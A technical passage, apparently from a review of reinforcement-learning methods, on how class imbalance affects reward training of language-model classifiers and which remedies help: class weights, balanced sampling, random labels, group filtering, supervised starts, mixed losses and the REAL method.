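Class weighting removes the pull towards a common label by paying more for rare ones. In the earlier 80/20 dataset, a policy without useful features gives A the same probability $p$ on every input. If a correct A earns $1/0.8=1.25$ and a correct B earns $1/0.2=5$, its expected reward is

$$0.8\times1.25\,p+0.2\times5\,(1-p)=p+(1-p)=1.$$

The slope is zero, so the average update no longer favours either label. Always answering A, always answering B and tossing a coin all earn an average reward of 1, and only a policy that uses its inputs can earn more.

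With these weights, expected reward equals balanced accuracy multiplied by the number of classes. The earlier policy that answers B whenever a certain phrase appears is less accurate than the constant policy, but it now earns more reward, at 1.4. It labels 280 of every 1,000 examples as B, and 160 of those labels are wrong. The designer has to decide before training whether that is acceptable for the intended use, because reward training pushes probabilities towards 0 and 1 and leaves little to adjust afterwards.

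Large weights also make the updates noisier. On a 99/1 dataset, each correct rare label would count 99 times as much as a correct common one. *Rethinking Loss Reweighting for Imbalance Learning as an Inverse Problem* (2026) describes a milder option for supervised training, which weights each class by one over the square root of its size. This reduces the ratio from 99 to about 10. Applied to rewards on the 80/20 data, it would reduce the pull towards A from four to one without weighting to two to one.

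Lin, Chen and Qi (2019) ran an early test in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Imbalanced Classification*. Their agent received rewards of ±1 on examples from the rare class and ±$\lambda$ on the rest, and it did best when $\lambda$ was the size of the rare class divided by the size of the common class. For 80/20 data this is 0.25, the same ratio of rewards as above. They report that the agent found more of the rare examples than other methods for imbalanced data.

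That experiment used Q-learning, which does not have policy gradient's slow updates for rare labels. It also ended each episode as soon as the agent misclassified a rare-class example, so an agent that values future rewards lost more than the stated penalty. The reward weights were therefore not the only protection for the rare class. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-class Imbalanced Training* (2022) later extended the scheme to more classes, with rewards inversely proportional to class size.

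Recent evidence is less direct. *PVminerLLM2* (2026) gives more weight to training examples that contain rare categories, but its model learns from pairs of preferred and rejected outputs. *DISCO Balances the Scales* (2025) studies GRPO with uneven data, but the imbalance is between subject domains rather than labels.

Class-weighted rewards have a further problem in standard GRPO, which cancels the weights. All rollouts on one input share the same true class, so the weight multiplies the rewards, their mean and their standard deviation equally. In a group of eight with two correct rollouts, each correct one gets an advantage of +1.73 whether the reward for a correct label is 1 or 4. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) also lists a version of GRPO that subtracts the mean but does not divide by the standard deviation. That version keeps the weight, so raising the reward from 1 to 4 raises the advantage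 from 0.75 to 3. In standard GRPO, the designer can instead multiply the advantage by the class weight after normalisation.

### Balanced sampling

Drawing equal numbers of examples from each class has the same average effect as weighting, and GRPO's normalisation does not cancel it. It also gives steadier updates. On 99/1 data, a balanced batch of 16 always contains eight rare examples, whereas a random batch has an 85% chance of containing none, so a large weight on the rare class would affect only occasional updates.

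Balanced sampling repeats rare examples more often than common ones. On the hospital readmission data, the model would see each returning patient about 3.5 times as often as each other patient, and on data with a 99/1 class split the ratio would be 99. If there are few rare examples, the policy may memorise them. Like weighting, balanced sampling also reduces accuracy somewhat while improving performance on rare classes.

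The most direct evidence from language models is the readmission experiment, in which balancing kept the rare label in regular use. That result comes from single runs, so it supports little more than trying balancing on uneven data with weak features.

### Random labels

If the policy gives the correct label a probability near zero, class weights and balanced batches can't help, because there are almost no successes to weight. Mixing in random labels supplies some successes. If there are ten labels and the trainer replaces 10% of the policy's choices with labels drawn uniformly at random, every label has at least a 1% chance of selection. Even at $p=0$, the correct label then appears about once in 100 draws, and at least once in 7.7% of groups of eight.

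The effect depends on the update rule. The standard correction for labels drawn from a different distribution multiplies each update by the policy's probability of the label divided by the probability with which it was actually drawn. If $p=0.0001$, the correct label now appears about 100 times as often, but each appearance is weighted by about 1/100, so the average update still equals the ordinary reward gradient.

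Without the correction, and with a baseline of zero, the average update is

$$\bigl(0.9\,p+0.01\bigr)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x).$$

This is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by the correct label's chance of selection. If one wrong label holds nearly all the remaining probability, raising the correct label's probability from 0.0001 to 0.5 takes about 240 time units, compared with 5,009 under the ordinary reward gradient.

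The zero baseline matters because a baseline of 0.5 would give the random wrong labels negative updates, and lowering them raises the label that already dominates. In this example, the dominant wrong label's logit would rise by an average of 0.035 per draw and the correct label's by 0.005. Using each group's mean reward as the baseline avoids this, since a group with no successes then produces no update.

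Random labels lower accuracy somewhat during training, when even a perfect policy would give a wrong label on 9% of draws, but the trainer can switch them off afterwards. They also become less effective as the number of labels grows. With a thousand labels, the correct one would appear by chance only once in 10,000 draws. With a language model, a random label may contradict the reasoning before it, and rewarding that combination could weaken the connection between the model's reasoning and its labels.

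The best evidence for choosing labels at random during training comes from the two-input bandit of Schaul and colleagues, where drawing labels uniformly removed the plateaus. Lin and colleagues also used random choices, but combined them with class-weighted rewards, so their result doesn't show what the random choices contributed. Because random labels worsened results in the bake-off on hundreds of datasets, they are more useful when the model has almost stopped choosing the correct label than as a default.

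### Filtering out unanimous groups

DAPO's dynamic sampling discards groups whose rollouts all earn the same reward and samples more inputs to replace them, so every group in the batch contributes to the update. If the correct label has a probability of 0.01, only 7.7% of groups of eight have mixed rewards, and the trainer has to sample about 13 inputs and 104 rollouts for each group it keeps. If the probability is zero, it discards every group, however many inputs it samples.

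Filtering alone can make a batch more uneven than the dataset. Suppose A is correct for 70% of inputs and B, C and D for 10% each, and that on every input the policy gives A a probability of 0.94 and each other label 0.02. Then 39% of groups are mixed on inputs whose correct label is A, compared with only 15% on other inputs, because a group that contains A and two other wrong labels still gets a reward of zero for every answer. After filtering, inputs whose correct label is A make up 86% of the batch.

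The filter puts about three times as many mixed groups into each update, which speeds up the drift but doesn't create this imbalance. It probably sped up the drift in the readmission experiment. Zhou and colleagues' class quotas prevent the majority class from filling the batch.

Filtering did help in another way, by directing more of the training to hard examples without anyone having to choose them. On the contract task, examples that the teacher model had failed made up 11.4% of the training data but 29.9% of the mixed groups. On the readmission task, the increase was smaller, from 20.6% to 24.4%.

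With short labels, some of those mixed groups are mixed only because of a lucky guess. Wang, Basu and colleagues point out that GRPO's clipping does not reduce the large advantage of a single success. Clipping limits how far a probability can move from its value when the rollout was sampled, and on the first update it has not yet moved. Filtering out the unanimous groups leaves these groups in, so lucky guesses make up a larger share of the batch.

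### Using the correct labels directly

When the correct labels are available, a short period of supervised training can move the policy out of the region where reward training is slow. In the two-label calculation, cross-entropy training raises the probability of the correct label from 0.001 to 0.2 in 2.9 time units, and reward training then raises it to 0.5 in another 3.3. Reward training alone takes 506 time units to raise it from 0.001 to 0.5.

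The quality of the supervised starting model can still affect results after reinforcement learning. Zhou and colleagues compared starting models whose teacher had used a rulebook with ones whose teacher had not. On readmission, reinforcement learning raised macro-F1 from 0.620 to 0.652 with the rulebook and from 0.567 to 0.607 without it, so most of the gap remained.

A good start can't change what the reward favours, however, and without balanced reward batches the readmission model drifted towards the majority label despite its balanced supervised training. A mixed loss keeps some supervised signal throughout. If the trainer adds cross-entropy with weight $\alpha$ to the reward objective, the correct logit on a single input grows at the rate

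$$(p+\alpha)(1-p).$$

With $\alpha=0.1$ and $p=0.001$, this is about 100 times as fast as reward training alone. On the 80/20 data, a policy without useful features would stop at about 97% A for $\alpha=0.1$ and 87% for $\alpha=1$, instead of drifting to 100%. B would then stay common enough to recover once better features develop. These figures come from the formulas, not from an experiment. For a model that reasons first, the trainer can sample the reasoning and then apply cross-entropy to the label that follows.

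### Rewards as Labels

Another option is to keep the sampled rollouts but replace the policy gradient with a classification loss. *Rewards as Labels* (Zhai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called REAL. The "labels" in the title are "correct rollout" and "incorrect rollout", not the classes of a dataset.

Each rollout gets a score $\bar s$, the average change in the log-probability of its tokens since the rollout was sampled. The loss is

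$$L=\log\Bigl(1+\sum_{\text{correct}}e^{-\bar s_i/\tau}\Bigr)+\log\Bigl(1+\sum_{\text{wrong}}e^{\bar s_j/\tau}\Bigr).$$

Minimising the loss raises the scores of correct rollouts and lowers those of wrong ones. No rollout can have a weight above $1/\tau$. At the first update all scores are zero, so with $\tau=0.5$ and one correct rollout in eight, the correct rollout has a weight of 1 and each wrong one 0.25.

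If all eight rollouts are wrong, each still has a weight of 0.22, whereas GRPO would make no update. This helps a collapsed classifier only a little. If the policy gives the wrong label a probability of 0.99 and all eight rollouts choose it, the update lowers that label's logit by only about 0.018 times the step size. The other labels gain in proportion to their current probabilities, so the update doesn't favour the correct one. REAL also still pulls the policy towards a majority label. For a policy without useful features, inputs labelled A and B produce exactly opposite updates on average, and A inputs are four times as common in the 80/20 data.

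On six mathematics benchmarks, REAL had the highest average accuracy.

| Method | 1.5-billion-parameter model | 7-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 43.1% | 59.2% |
| DAPO | 45.9% | 57.0% |
| GSPO, which clips whole answers instead of tokens | 51.9% | 61.5% |
| REAL | 52.6% | 63.2% |

A simpler version with ordinary binary cross-entropy reached 50.4% on the smaller model. During that model's training, entropy collapsed under GRPO and exploded under DAPO but remained stable under REAL.

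Zhai and colleagues attribute the gains to correcting GRPO's token weights, which they say are too low for correct tokens that have become less likely and too high for wrong tokens that have become more likely. But in their measurements, only 0.22% of the tokens in correct rollouts had a clearly reduced weight, and 0.34% of those in wrong rollouts had a clearly increased one. Nearly all the others were within about 2% of the normal weight, so this is probably not the full explanation. The extra signal from unanimous groups may have contributed more. None of these tests involved labelling.

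### When to train on rewards alone

If a classifier outputs a label directly and the correct labels are known, there is little reason to train it on sampled rewards. Cross-entropy gives a strong update on every wrong answer and avoids most of the failures described so far. Even when some mistakes are worse than others, the trainer can compute the expected reward exactly by summing over the labels, although the surrogate loss of Chen, Gummadi and colleagues is usually easier to optimise.

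Reward-only training is justified when nobody knows whether the choices the policy did not make would have been correct, as in a log of recommendations and clicks. It is also reasonable when the model must write its own reasoning and no good examples exist, or when the score depends on a whole set of outputs.

The benefit may be more in the reasoning than in the labels. Zhou and colleagues compared their full method with an ordinary supervised classifier built on the same base model.

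| Task | Macro-F1, supervised classifier | Macro-F1, full method | Explanation score, supervised classifier | Explanation score, full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts | 0.847 | 0.851 | 3.43 | 4.48 |
| Paper reviews | 0.825 | 0.825 | 2.97 | 3.44 |
| Readmission | 0.630 | 0.652 | 3.36 | 4.31 |

Another language model rated the explanations on a scale from 1 to 5. The supervised classifier writes no explanations, so the experimenters substituted the input words that most influenced its answer, which put it at a disadvantage. The full method's advantage in labelling is at most about two points. A team that needs only labels could reasonably start with the supervised classifier and use class weights if it cares about rare classes.

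### Matching the remedy to the cause

Two remedies apply only to particular kinds of reward. When several labels are correct, inverse probability scaling can keep them all in use, but according to *MS-TTRL* (2026), it amplifies noise from rare answers whose correctness is uncertain. When the reward is the model's own majority vote, leaving the answer tokens out of the update can prevent one answer from dominating.

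| Mechanism | Symptom | Remedy | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy rarely samples the correct label | Many groups are entirely wrong, and a label's count stays near zero | Supervised start, mixed loss or random labels | Strong for supervised training in controlled image tests; mostly calculation for mixed losses |
| The majority label is the best guess when features are weak | Accuracy holds steady while recall on rare classes falls | Balanced sampling or class weights | Clear mathematics; single runs with language models |
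| Updates on some inputs undo learning on others | Classes stall and recover at different times | Supervised loss or uniformly drawn training labels | Strong in small bandits; indirect in language models |
| Large steps end exploration early | Entropy drops while reward is still low | Smaller steps, then entropy control | Good for step size in movement tasks; mixed for entropy control in mathematics |
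| Unanimous groups carry no signal | Few groups are mixed, and training is slow | Filtering with a quota for each class | One study of three labelling tasks |
| Several correct labels earn the same reward | One correct label replaces the others at no cost in reward | Inverse probability scaling or an explicit target distribution | Good on small problems with known answers |
| The majority vote rewards a shared mistake | Agreement and reward rise while accuracy falls | Outside checks or answer masking | Good in mathematics; little testing on fixed labels |
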